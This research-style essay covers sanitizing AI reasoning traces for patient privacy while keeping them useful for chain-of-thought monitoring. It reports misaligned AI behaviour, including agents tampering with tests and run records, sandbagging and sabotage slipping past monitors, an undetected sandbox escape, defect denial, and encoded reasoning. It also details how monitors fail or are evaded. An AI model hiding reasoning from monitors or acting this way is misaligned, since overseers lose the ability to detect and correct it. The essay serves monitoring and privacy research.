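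A tester can check the test's sensitivity by planting a code. For example, the tester could train a model to use "overall" and "in general" as described above, on a task that requires the encoded information, and put its traces through the same procedure. If the two students still score equally, the test can't detect even this code, so equal scores on ordinary traces are weak evidence that those traces contain no code.

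### Losses that have nothing to do with a code

Paraphrasing can remove steps that any reader would have understood. In one of Roger's published examples, the model correctly calculates that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then decides to double-check. The paraphrase adds a claim, before the check, that the result is wrong. The student trained on paraphrases also called correct steps wrong and started over. If such changes had lowered its score, the cause would have been bad paraphrasing rather than the loss of a hidden code.

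To check whether paraphrasing removed ordinary content, the tester can give the original and paraphrased traces to an outside reader that doesn't know any hidden code. If the outside reader also answers fewer questions correctly with the paraphrases, they have lost ordinary content. If only the student does worse, a hidden code is more likely, although the new style may still be harder to learn. A second paraphraser with a different style helps to test that explanation.

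Paraphrasing can also raise a student's score. In *Shape of Thought*, a language model paraphrased reasoning written by people, and students learned better from the paraphrases, apparently because the text was closer to what a language model would write. Traces from a reasoning model are already machine-written, so the effect may be smaller for them. But if losing a code lowers the score by 3 points and a more familiar style raises it by 3, the two students will score the same and the tester will miss the loss.

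### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A student model may learn its teacher's traits as well as how to solve problems, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, beginning one answer with "Purrfect!", even though the numbers contained no mention of cats.

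Cloud and colleagues compared these students with others trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait, and those other students didn't acquire it. A model that saw the numbers from the teacher with the trait in its prompt, instead of being trained on them, didn't acquire it either, so the trait didn't seem to be something a model could pick up just by reading the numbers.

The researchers found the same effect with reasoning traces. Training on insecure code had made the teacher in this experiment broadly misaligned, meaning that it often gave harmful answers. It wrote traces for school maths problems, and the researchers removed any that were wrong or showed signs of misalignment. Students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than students of ordinary teachers did.

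The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. When a student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. The student then becomes more like the teacher, even in ways unrelated to the text it is imitating.

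The effect isn't universal even among models that share a base. It appeared reliably with GPT‑4o and the GPT‑4.1 models, and researchers also found it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. According to its title, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that is right, a developer who retrains the whole network may not see the effect. Outsiders can't easily check this for the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

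### The author and the omitted content

Subliminal learning complicates efforts to find out what traces contain by training a student on them. Suppose a tester trains one student on sanitized traces from a coding agent that often tampers with its tests, and another on traces from an agent that never does. If the first student tampers more, its traces carried some sign of the agent's tendency. A monitor might still be unable to tell from a particular trace whether the agent tampered on that run, because the student may have learned from general patterns that appear even in traces from runs where the agent behaved well.

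To test for the omitted content itself, the tester should use one agent and vary only what it did. The tester labels each trace by whether the agent tampered, trains a reader on some of the labeled traces, and has the reader classify new ones. The agent's general habits are the same in both groups, so they can't help the reader tell the groups apart. The tasks should match too, as with any control traces.

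The clinic's diagnoses are even less like the traits in these experiments. The teacher was prompted to love cats in every example, and the student had a large set of examples to learn from. Diagnoses vary between patients, so a student trained on everyone's traces has no constant trait to absorb. A clinic that treated only patients with HIV could be an exception. Its model would get the same diagnosis in every prompt, just as the cat-loving teachers got their trait from a prompt, and a student might in principle acquire a tendency to assume that diagnosis. This would reveal something about the clinic but wouldn't help distinguish one patient from another.

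The same effect could influence Anthropic's paraphrase test, because its students share a base model with the model that wrote the traces. Training on the original traces might make a student more like that model in general, while paraphrases by a different model would probably carry less of this resemblance. The student trained on the originals could then score higher because of this resemblance, even if the traces contain no coded reasoning. Repeating the test with a student from another base model would help separate the two explanations, as long as that student is strong enough to learn from the traces.

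### Which results support which conclusions

| Result | Conclusion it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A student with empty traces does as well as one trained on the originals | The student doesn't need written reasoning for these tasks | Whether traces on harder tasks contain a code |
| The students trained on originals and paraphrases score equally, and the first matches the model that wrote the traces | The model probably gains little on these tasks from wording that the paraphraser changed | Codes based on meaning, other tasks, and content missing from the trace altogether |
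| The two students score equally, but both do much worse than the original model | None about encoding, since the student may not have learned the code | Almost everything |
| The student trained on paraphrases does worse, and so does an outside reader given them | The paraphrases probably lost ordinary content | Whether they lost a code as well |
| Only the student does worse, with several different paraphrasers | Encoded reasoning is a serious possibility | Inherited habits, and what the code says |
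| A student acquires the teacher's trait only when they share a base model | The traces carry information about their author | Whether any trace reveals what its author omitted |
| Students from other base models acquire the trait too | The traces probably convey it in a form that other models can learn | Whether a reader can identify it in a single trace |

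## What a failed recovery attempt shows

Suppose the clinic gives an attacker 60 sanitized traces, each about a different patient, and the attacker can't name the omitted diagnosis in any of them. This is evidence only about that attacker, using those prompts and that auxiliary information. A different method can give a very different result. When Xin and colleagues used embeddings instead of a word search, the link rate on the same redacted records rose from 36% to 79%. Anyone who keeps the traces can also attack them again in a few years with a better model.

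### How much zero out of 60 rules out

If an attacker can recover the diagnosis from a share r of all such traces, the chance of failing on n independent traces in a row is (1 − r)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Traces attacked, with no recovery | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
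| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 60 failed attempts, the true recovery rate could still be about 5%, and after 300 it could be about 1%. If the clinic has traces from 10,000 patients on file, 1% is 100 people.

The limit assumes that the traces are independent. If the 60 traces come from only 12 patients, and the attacker tends to succeed or fail on all of a patient's traces together, the test gives little more information than 12 trials would, and the limit rises to 22%.

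The limit also applies only to the average recovery rate across traces of the kind tested. A rate of 1% could mean that every patient runs a small risk, or that the attacker always recovers the diagnosis of one patient in a hundred, such as the cathedral organist. If only 15 of the 300 patients have an unusual occupation, the test provides little evidence about their risk, because zero recoveries among 15 patients is compatible with a rate of 18%.

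This calculation suits free guessing, where a lucky hit is rare. In a forced choice between two equally likely answers, an attacker who learns nothing gets about half right, so a null result is a score near 50%. For 150 correct answers out of 300, the 95% interval runs from 44.4% to 55.6%. An attacker who knew the answer for 11% of the traces and guessed the rest would score about 55.5%, which is within that interval, so the test can't rule out that level of recovery. The free-guessing limit of 1% is tighter, but it covers only cases in which the attacker names the diagnosis outright.

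### Planting leaks that the attacker should find

These limits apply regardless of the attacker's skill. A tester can check that skill by planting known leaks among the traces without telling the attacker where they are. Sentences that the editor deleted make good planted leaks, because an invented sentence may stand out. To plant a code, the tester can write "overall" in control traces assigned to HIV and "in general" in the other control traces.

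In the invented example below, the tester plants 40 leaks of each kind. The same attacker has recovered nothing from 300 real traces.

| Planted leak | Found by the attacker | Highest rate of real leaks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| The word "HIV", left in once | 40 of 40 | 1.0% |
| "Her current medicines rule out simvastatin" | 28 of 40 | 1.4% |
| "Condition K" instead of "HIV" | 10 of 40 | 4% |
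| "Overall" for HIV, "in general" for everyone else | 0 of 40 | No limit |

The last column divides the 1% limit by the share of planted leaks that the attacker found. An attacker who finds only a quarter of them would miss most real leaks of the same kind too, so the limit rises to 4%. The share is also an estimate. If the attacker finds 10 of 40 planted leaks, the 95% interval runs from 14% to 40%, and at the lower end the limit would be 7%. An attacker who finds none of the planted codes provides no evidence about whether real traces leak codes, however many traces the test includes.

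The tester also needs to include clean traces, since an attacker who always answers "HIV" will find every planted leak. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* accounts for this by multiplying the share of positive cases that a monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. An attacker who always answers "HIV" would score zero, while one who finds 70% of the planted leaks and clears 90% of the clean traces would score 0.63.

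The detection rate also determines how much a null result should lower suspicion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has learned a code. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 17% if the attack would have detected such a code 80% of the time, but only to 47% if it would have done so 10% of the time.

Developers already make a similar estimate for monitors by telling a model to misbehave without being caught and counting how often the monitor notices. According to Forkast, a monitor that read only the traces caught nearly 100% of such runs with OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11% with its successor, GPT‑6 Astra. If the monitor raised no alarm in 300 runs, the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour would therefore be about 1% for the older model and at least 9% for the newer one. These figures apply to models told to evade the monitor, and a monitor may do better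 on runs without that instruction.

### Four reasons for finding nothing

An attempt to recover omitted information may fail because the information was removed, because the attack was too weak, because the model encoded the information too well, or because the model reasoned internally without writing it down. If someone edited the traces after the model had finished, usually only the first two explanations are possible, since the editing can't have changed how the model reasoned. All four are possible if an instruction or training kept the information out of the traces.

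The most useful first check is whether the model can still do the task without a trace. The tester can switch the reasoning off, or write the start of the answer and stop the model after a few more words so that it can't reason in the answer. Suppose the clinic tests its model on patients whose diagnosis is the only sign that simvastatin is unsafe. The model picks a safe drug for 95% of them when it writes a trace, and for 50% when the tester removes the diagnosis from the prompt.

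If the model still picks a safe drug 93% of the time without a reasoning trace, it can take the diagnosis from the prompt and do the rest of the reasoning internally. Internalized reasoning is then the most likely explanation for the null result, though not a certain one, because a model may write in code even when it doesn't need to.

If the score falls to 55% without a trace, the model needs to write something to score higher. That could be a coded diagnosis or an ordinary step such as checking the patient's kidney function. The extra words might also help without conveying anything. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that frontier models can do consequential computation that leaves nothing interpretable in the text they write.

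A transplant test can distinguish these possibilities. The tester takes a trace from a run whose prompt included the diagnosis, cuts it off before it names a drug, and gives it to the model with a prompt that doesn't mention the diagnosis. If the model avoids simvastatin much more often than it does without the trace, the trace must be supplying the missing information. The tester can then give the same cut trace to outside readers. If they can use it too, the original attacker was too weak. If only the clinic's own model can use it, the trace probably contains a code, although this comparison depends on how capable the outside readers are.

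| Explanation | Does the choice of drug still reflect the diagnosis? | Does the model manage without a trace? | What does a transplanted trace do? | Does the attacker find planted leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed, and the model no longer uses it | No | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Attacker too weak | Usually | Either | Helps the model and good outside readers | Misses even readable ones |
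| Code too good | Yes | Usually not | Helps the model but not outside readers | Finds readable ones, misses coded ones |
| Reasoning internalized | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Yes |

A real model might do both, choosing the drug internally for most patients and writing coded notes only for the complicated ones. Averages over all patients would then hide the code, so it helps to test easy and hard cases separately.

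Intentions are harder to test because the tester can't remove them from the prompt. A fifth, innocent explanation is that the agent never had the intention. The tester can still make a coding agent act without writing a trace and count how often it tampers with its tests. If it tampers just as often, it doesn't need to plan the tampering in writing. That might explain why penalized thoughts vanished from the traces in Baker and colleagues' study while the cheating continued. If the tampering stops, the agent partly relied on the trace to do it, which is a reason to monitor the trace more closely.

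### What models can do without writing

Internalized reasoning has become a much more plausible explanation during 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute used maths problems to measure how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out steps. It rated each problem by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网, GPT‑6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only about six.

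Nobody has measured the same limit for choosing a cholesterol drug, and a model that does algebra well without writing out its steps may be worse at pharmacology under the same conditions. But looking up one drug interaction is surely easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model may well have considered the diagnosis even if its trace shows no sign of it.

The institute published these results in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In May, it had predicted that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention.

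OpenAI's November study gives little reason to expect the trend to reverse. Models get better at reasoning without a trace as they get better at predicting text, and developers can't easily give up better prediction because it is the purpose of pretraining. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model's ability to reason without a trace and its control over the trace are imperfect proxies for how easily it can be monitored.

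### Control over the trace

In OpenAI's study in March, frontier models obeyed instructions about their traces between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. This is reassuring because a model that can't keep a word out of its trace is unlikely to be hiding a whole plan there. The study used more than 13,000 tasks, each of which added an instruction about the trace to a problem from one of five existing benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, tool use and programming.

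The models seemed to understand what they had to do. They often remarked in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. An automated search found prompts that worked better, but those prompts hardly helped with new kinds of instruction.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Reinforcement learning on maths cut one 7-billion-parameter model's score by more than a factor of ten. This seems to contradict the November study, in which reinforcement learning could increase control. But the March result came from one small model trained on one subject, so both results may be right. The effect may depend on what the training rewards.

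OpenAI warned at the time that it didn't know why models' control over their traces was so low or whether it would stay low. Control has since risen. Forkast gives scores of 16.1% for GPT‑5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT‑6 Astra on traces of matched length, so trace length can't explain the rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra controls its trace better than Sol did, and adds that Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating. The Stack reported that an independent review by the AI Security Institute also found Astra more opaque than its predecessors.

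Some of the drop in incriminating remarks may reflect less misbehavior, because OpenAI also found that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. However, when OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors in tests, the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

These tests all measure what a model can do when asked. The institute's results on omitting content also come from explicit instructions, and 凤凰网 notes that its report has no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use. The results apply directly to the clinic, which does give the instruction, but for a safety monitor they only remove a reason for confidence. In March, a monitor who found nothing suspicious in a trace could argue that the model would have been unable to keep suspicious content out, but that argument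 is now weak for the best models.

### When the model suspects a test

Statistical limits such as 3/n assume that the traces in the test resemble the traces that matter. This assumption is doubtful when models can tell they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

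Suppose a tester attacks 300 traces from special test runs and recovers nothing. If the model writes more guardedly in tests, the true recovery rate on its everyday traces could be well above 1%, and adding more test runs won't correct the error. It is safer to sample traces from ordinary work and find out the right answers afterwards. The clinic can do this from its medical records. A developer can check a coding agent's change history for altered tests, although that won't reveal tampering the agent considered and decided against.

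A tester can also compare trace lengths. If everyday traces are twice as long as test traces on similar tasks, the difference could matter, and the tester shouldn't assume that the limit for one set applies to the other.

### When a model has to write things down

The best reason to trust a null result is that, as Korbak and colleagues argue, a model can't work through a long enough chain of steps without writing it in the trace. If a harmful plan needs such a chain and the trace contains no sign of it, the model probably didn't carry out the plan. Schulz and colleagues point out that essentially the only gap in this argument is that the model might do the necessary writing in text that appears to be about something else.

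A network can do some long tasks without writing anything down. For example, it can work through a long series of coin flips in parallel. But in a shell game, where a series of moves rearranges five cups with a ball under one of them, the order of the moves matters, so the network can't just count them. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a given network can track only a limited number of these moves internally, and has to write down the positions in longer games.

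Few real tasks come with a proof of this kind, so testers have to rely on the no-trace test. If a model consistently fails to plan an attack when it must answer immediately, but succeeds when it can write out its reasoning, it needs the trace for that task. Testers have to repeat the test for each new model, because an attack plan as hard as a 20-minute maths problem would have been beyond the earlier models' silent reasoning, but perhaps not beyond Astra's.

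Schulz and colleagues found that models learn to hide a given message in innocent text far more easily than they learn to reason covertly in such text. They also know of no production model that has been caught doing this kind of reasoning. They list three possible explanations: training has put little direct pressure on traces, models have had too little control over them, and the skill is hard to learn. The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which traces influenced reward, slightly weaken the first explanation. The second is becoming weaker as models' control improves. The third is currently the strongest.

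OpenAI reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning in Astra and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The inference is sensible, but because it rests on a null result, its strength depends on how many traces OpenAI searched and whether the search would have found a deliberately planted code. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

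Long reasoning also helps the monitor by giving the model more chances to slip. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trying to omit something reveals it once in every 10,000 words on average. It would successfully omit it throughout a 1,000-word trace about 90% of the time, but throughout a 30,000-word trace only about 5% of the time. This pattern fits the evidence. OpenAI's models had less control over their reasoning when they reasoned for longer, and the AI Security Institute found that even recent models struggle to leave content out over tens of thousands of words.

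Complicated behaviour is also easier to catch from actions alone. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach) while a monitor read their actions but not their traces. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. But the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

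Real incidents also provide some evidence. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. According to the same report, their reasoning stayed transparent when they did so. The outside evaluator METR found no sign that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

Limits on silent reasoning help a monitor most against elaborate plans. An agent could still make a program exit before its tests run and never mention it in the trace. These limits help a privacy officer even less, because the model only has to read a diagnosis in the prompt and nothing forces it to copy the diagnosis into the trace. The drug recommendation or a stray remark might still reveal the diagnosis, and the officer can find out only by trying to recover it from the traces.

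## Deciding how to sanitize a trace that others must also monitor

A developer whose traces fail a recovery test can edit copies of them, instruct or train the model to leave information out, or keep the traces as they are and limit who reads them. Statistical offices routinely use the last option. *Microdata* treats restricted access as an alternative to altering the data, and notes that an office can do both.

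| Method | Privacy | Monitor's evidence | Model's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a copy | Protects against readers of the copy, but the original still exists | Complete, if the monitor gets the original | Unchanged, unless the developer later trains on the edited copies |
| Instructing the model | Depends on how well the model obeys and on what readers can infer | Weaker for every reader | No reward for hiding, but the method relies on a skill that could also hide misbehaviour |
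| Training the model | Can remove most explicit mentions | Weaker for every reader, possibly on other subjects too | A penalty can reward substitute words or internalized reasoning |
| Restricting access | Protects against outsiders, but not against insiders or a breach | Complete | Unchanged |

Editing a copy and restricting access both leave the model unchanged, so they suit traces that someone has to monitor. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) object in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* that editing only moves the problem, because the editing software must read the private data and becomes a target itself. They want models to "think privately" from the start.

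### Instructions to leave out personal data

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would write placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning when told to. They wrote 20 synthetic user profiles with 26 details each, such as age and health conditions. Each prompt gave the model a profile and a task, such as booking a restaurant table, and asked for one of the details. The model had to decide whether sharing it was appropriate.

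Seven of the eight reasoning models used at least one placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer. DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 5%. Between 19% and 78% of the traces contained personal data. Most of these leaks were very simple. For example, when asked about the user's age, the model wrote the age down before considering whether to share it.

When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of traces with personal data rose by about 12 percentage points, although the answers revealed less of it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are usually easier to monitor, so a clinic that shortens its traces for privacy may make them harder to monitor.

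*Safer Reasoning Traces* tested six models by putting one synthetic personal detail in each prompt and asking for it, with 100 tests per model for each of 11 kinds of detail. The models repeated the detail in 52.3% of plain replies, and in 86.3% when the prompt also requested step-by-step reasoning. Because the prompts asked for the detail, these figures mainly show that models are less likely to withhold requested details when they have to explain their steps. They don't show how often a trace contains details that nobody requested.

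Both studies counted personal data only when it appeared in the text, not when a reader could infer it. Newer models obey instructions about their traces much more often, so a clinic using one might find few explicit mentions of personal data and conclude that its traces are safe, even if a reader could still infer that data.

### What remains when the explicit mentions are gone

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of leak, but in assistants' replies to other people, not in reasoning traces. The assistant's memory of its user included records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy or a religion. The assistant had to answer a routine message, such as one from someone arranging a hotel. A second model read only the message and the reply, and made three guesses about the user. In one reply, the assistant never mentioned diabetes but asked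 for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast.

Huang and colleagues took five replies per case and counted a leak if any reply revealed the attribute. For inferred leaks, they subtracted the rate at which the reader guessed the attribute when the memory didn't contain it.

| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
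|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |

The privacy prompt removed nearly all explicit mentions but only 16% to 38% of inferred leaks. The tasks in this test didn't require the assistant to act on the sensitive attribute. A clinic's model has to act on the diagnosis, so its traces may well reveal more.

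Refusals can also reveal a fact. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, users asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. If the two groups are the same size, a refusal means a 75% chance that the person has a diagnosis, up from 50%. The model had looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, and the diagnosis influenced its decision. A filter that searches for names and diagnoses would not flag the refusal.

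### Training models to leave personal data out

Das and colleagues compared a detailed privacy prompt with fine-tuning on 350 medical and financial examples with traces that avoided private details. They measured the share of each trace that repeated personal information from the prompt.

| Model | No intervention | Privacy prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑OSS‑20B | 5.0% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
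| DeepSeek‑R1‑Qwen‑7B | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Phi‑4 | 12.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

(The table omits a fifth model, QwQ‑32B, because its published reduction from fine-tuning is larger than its starting rate, which is impossible.)

Das and colleagues conclude that stronger models respond best to prompting and weaker ones need fine-tuning. That pattern comes from privacy scores that GPT‑4o‑mini assigned to the outputs. In direct counts of personal information in the traces, fine-tuning did better than prompting for all four models. Prompting improved GPT‑OSS‑20B's privacy score, even though the share of personal information in its traces rose slightly. Scores for the usefulness of the answers stayed above 95 out of 100 throughout.

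This study also checked only for personal data stated explicitly in the text. It doesn't show whether a reader could infer the missing details, or whether the fine-tuned models were expressing them in another form. These models seem less likely to have developed a code than the ones in Skaf and colleagues' experiments, because they imitated clean examples and weren't rewarded for getting around a filter, but a developer would still have to test for one.

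*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) starts from the idea that models leak private data because they are bad at following instructions inside their traces. Its training examples therefore contain no private data and instead give instructions such as to reason in the voice of Albert Einstein. If the idea is right, a model that learns to keep a diagnosis out of its trace may also be learning to control the trace in other ways, including some that could mislead a monitor.

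Training only the answers doesn't fully avoid the problem, because it can change the traces too. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* proposes two ways to reduce this effect, but a clinic that trains its model to omit diagnoses from answers should still retest the traces.

### Editing before the model answers

An editor can change a trace before or after the model uses it to write an answer. Green and colleagues tested the first approach by letting each model finish reasoning, then replacing the personal data in its trace with placeholders before it answered. On average, the proportion of prompts without an inappropriate disclosure rose by 3 percentage points, but the proportion of details that the models shared when they should have fell by 8 points.

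Some models lost up to 15 points of usefulness, but QwQ‑32B lost only 2 and DeepSeek‑R1 gained 5. Those two models took the details from the prompt instead of the trace, so the placeholders hardly mattered. The other models may have needed the personal data to reach their answers, or the placeholders may have made them more cautious. Editing a copy of the trace after the model has answered avoids this loss.

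Either way, the editor has to find the private data first. *Safer Reasoning Traces* compared five filters and found that none was best. Claude Opus, used as a judge, caught about 85% of leaks on average, compared with 41% for simple pattern matching. But on a score that gives serious leaks more weight, Opus got over 0.99 on text from Llama and Mixtral and only 0.26 on text from DeepSeek‑R1. A smaller model that recognizes names and other entities never scored below 0.62. A clinic should therefore test a filter on traces from the model it uses.

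*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) edits the trace while the model is still working. The goal is unlearning, or making a model behave as though it had never learned certain facts. Earlier methods often removed a fact from the answer but left it in the trace. The one that cleaned traces most thoroughly also broke the model's reasoning on at least 95% of questions about the forgotten facts, reducing its output to repetitive nonsense.

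REDaCT works in four steps:

1. A small classifier checks the trace one sentence at a time for facts that the model should have forgotten.
2. At the first leak, the system deletes that sentence and everything after it.
3. It inserts a "corrective embedding", a set of numbers that the model reads as if they were words. Maccoby and Wang trained these numbers in advance to steer the model towards a refusal.
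4. The model continues from there, and the classifier checks the new text.

They tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that had learned biographies of fictional authors. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a judge found no forgotten facts in the answers, even in paraphrase, and gave the traces at least 0.977 out of 1 for forgetting. Every answer was a coherent refusal. Indirect questions also produced no leaks in the answers, but the lowest trace score was 0.921. Responses to questions about forgotten authors took 5.9% longer.

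This goes further than counting exact repeats, but it doesn't test what a reader could infer from several harmless sentences together. Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that leaks spread over several sentences may be harder to locate. A refusal could also suggest to a reader that an author is on the list to be forgotten, because the classifier raised no false alarms on the authors it was supposed to leave alone.

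REDaCT doesn't change the model's weights, so it gives the model no new incentive to hide anything. But "I don't know" reflects the system's policy more than the model's knowledge, because the facts are still in the weights. A monitor who receives only the final trace won't see what the model wrote first, so the operator should keep the deleted drafts for the monitor. The method suits facts that a model should never use, but not facts it needs to help someone, such as a patient's diagnosis at a clinic.

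### Restricting access to the original

Statistical offices offer several levels of access to their data. Anyone can download a public file, so the office has to build all the protection into the data. Researchers can get a more detailed file under a licence. For more detail, they can work under supervision in a data laboratory, where staff check the results before releasing them. With remote execution, researchers never receive the data but send in a program, which the office runs before returning the checked results.

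Remote execution suits traces particularly well because the monitor is often a program. A clinic can run the monitoring model on the original traces inside its own secure system and release only the alerts. Staff still have to check the alerts first, since an alert such as "concealed an HIV drug interaction" reveals the diagnosis as clearly as the trace does.

Restricting access to traces does not protect against the people who have access, and Das and colleagues count company insiders who can read logs among the possible attackers. Restriction also makes outside scrutiny harder. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that developers should give third parties access to traces and publish four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the traces improve detection. Its audit found that Anthropic,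 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each omit at least one of these indicators.

Access to a trace also cannot restore evidence that the model never wrote. A LessWrong post, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, predicts that within a year trace monitoring will very probably no longer do the job OpenAI now relies on it for.

### Training traces to reveal more

A developer can also train a model in the opposite direction, so that its traces reveal more about what it will do. *Monitorability Is Trainable* does this by generating several traces and outputs for each prompt. The reward for a trace z followed by an output o is

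r = (1/L) × [log P(o | x, z) − log P̄(o | x)]

where x is the prompt, L is the length of the output, P(o | x, z) is the probability that the model gives the output after this trace, and P̄(o | x) is the average of that probability over all the traces for the prompt. Suppose a recommendation of pravastatin has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so its own trace makes the recommendation about 2.3 times as likely as average and earns a positive reward. If the model ignored its traces, all four probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero. The training concentrates on the least informative traces by giving no extra credit to the best quarter.

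The method partly repaired traces that other training had damaged. In the coding experiment described earlier, the monitor caught far more bad programs after this training, and the share of programs that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. To find out why, the researchers had one version of the model write code from the other version's traces. Most of the improvement came from the new traces, which even the old version could turn into correct programs.

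In a second experiment, a customer-support model had read documents about hiding product defects and about a monitor that would punish such plans. It denied defects in 55.6% of relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After the repair training, it denied defects in 24.5% of relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. A third model had learned to write shorter traces. On science questions, the repair training recovered 56% of the monitorability this model had lost, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

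These are partial repairs, since the monitor in the coding experiment still missed more than 60% of the bad programs. The researchers penalize new private codes but say that this can't guarantee that none will appear. They also leave open whether the gains survive further training or a model that tries to evade monitoring. And because the reward concerns only the output, a plan the agent considered and dropped might never appear in the trace.

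The effect on privacy is less clear, because none of these experiments involved personal data. All the traces in a comparison share one prompt, so the reward doesn't directly favour repeating a diagnosis that the prompt already contains. But it favours making clear which drug will follow, and the drug can hint at the diagnosis, so a clinic that used this training would have to repeat its privacy tests.

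### A medical assistant with several audiences

Suppose a clinic logs its AI assistant's traces, publishes some for researchers, and uses a monitor to check whether the assistant conceals drug interactions. The clinic first removes names and addresses from the prompts, because the choice of drug doesn't depend on them and the assistant can't repeat what it never received. The diagnosis has to stay in the prompts, and the clinic doesn't tell or train the assistant to hide it.

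The clinic then tests four versions of 400 traces, half of them about patients with HIV. An attacker who knows only each patient's age and sex correctly guesses 60% of the time whether the patient has HIV. The monitor has to find concealed interactions that the testers planted, and it wrongly flags about 5% of the clean traces in every version. The figures are invented.

| Version | Attacker's correct guesses | Concealed interactions caught |
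|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 90% |
| Jobs, places and dates made vaguer | 98% | 89% |
| The words for the diagnosis also deleted | 81% | 70% |
| All reasoning about drugs also deleted | 63% | 30% |

No version is good enough for both purposes. The last one protects the diagnosis best, but a monitor reading it would miss most of the concealment. The clinic therefore gives each party a different version.

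| Party | What it receives | Test that it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring model, inside the clinic's secure system | The original trace | The monitor finds planted concealment, and an attacker who sees only the alerts can't guess diagnoses better than before |
| Human safety reviewers | Flagged traces with vaguer personal details but with the diagnosis | Reviewers still recognize the concealment, and an attacker with a staff member's local knowledge can't link traces to patients |
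| Engineers who maintain the software | A log of errors and timings, with the medical reasoning deleted | An attacker with all of one patient's entries can't guess the diagnosis better than without them |
| Researchers and the public | A selection without drug reasoning or unusual patients | Agents with web access can't identify patients, and forced choices about the diagnosis stay close to the 60% baseline |

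If a reviewer can't understand a case without the deleted details, a second member of staff can approve access to the original. The clinic should record each request and delete old originals on a fixed schedule. Early deletion limits the damage from a breach, but it prevents anyone from investigating a problem found later.

The versions also have to be safe when combined. An engineer might match a published trace to the log by its length or time, and then learn when the patient visited. The clinic can use separate case numbers for each version, remove exact times from the published traces, and have a test attacker try to recover the omitted information using both versions.

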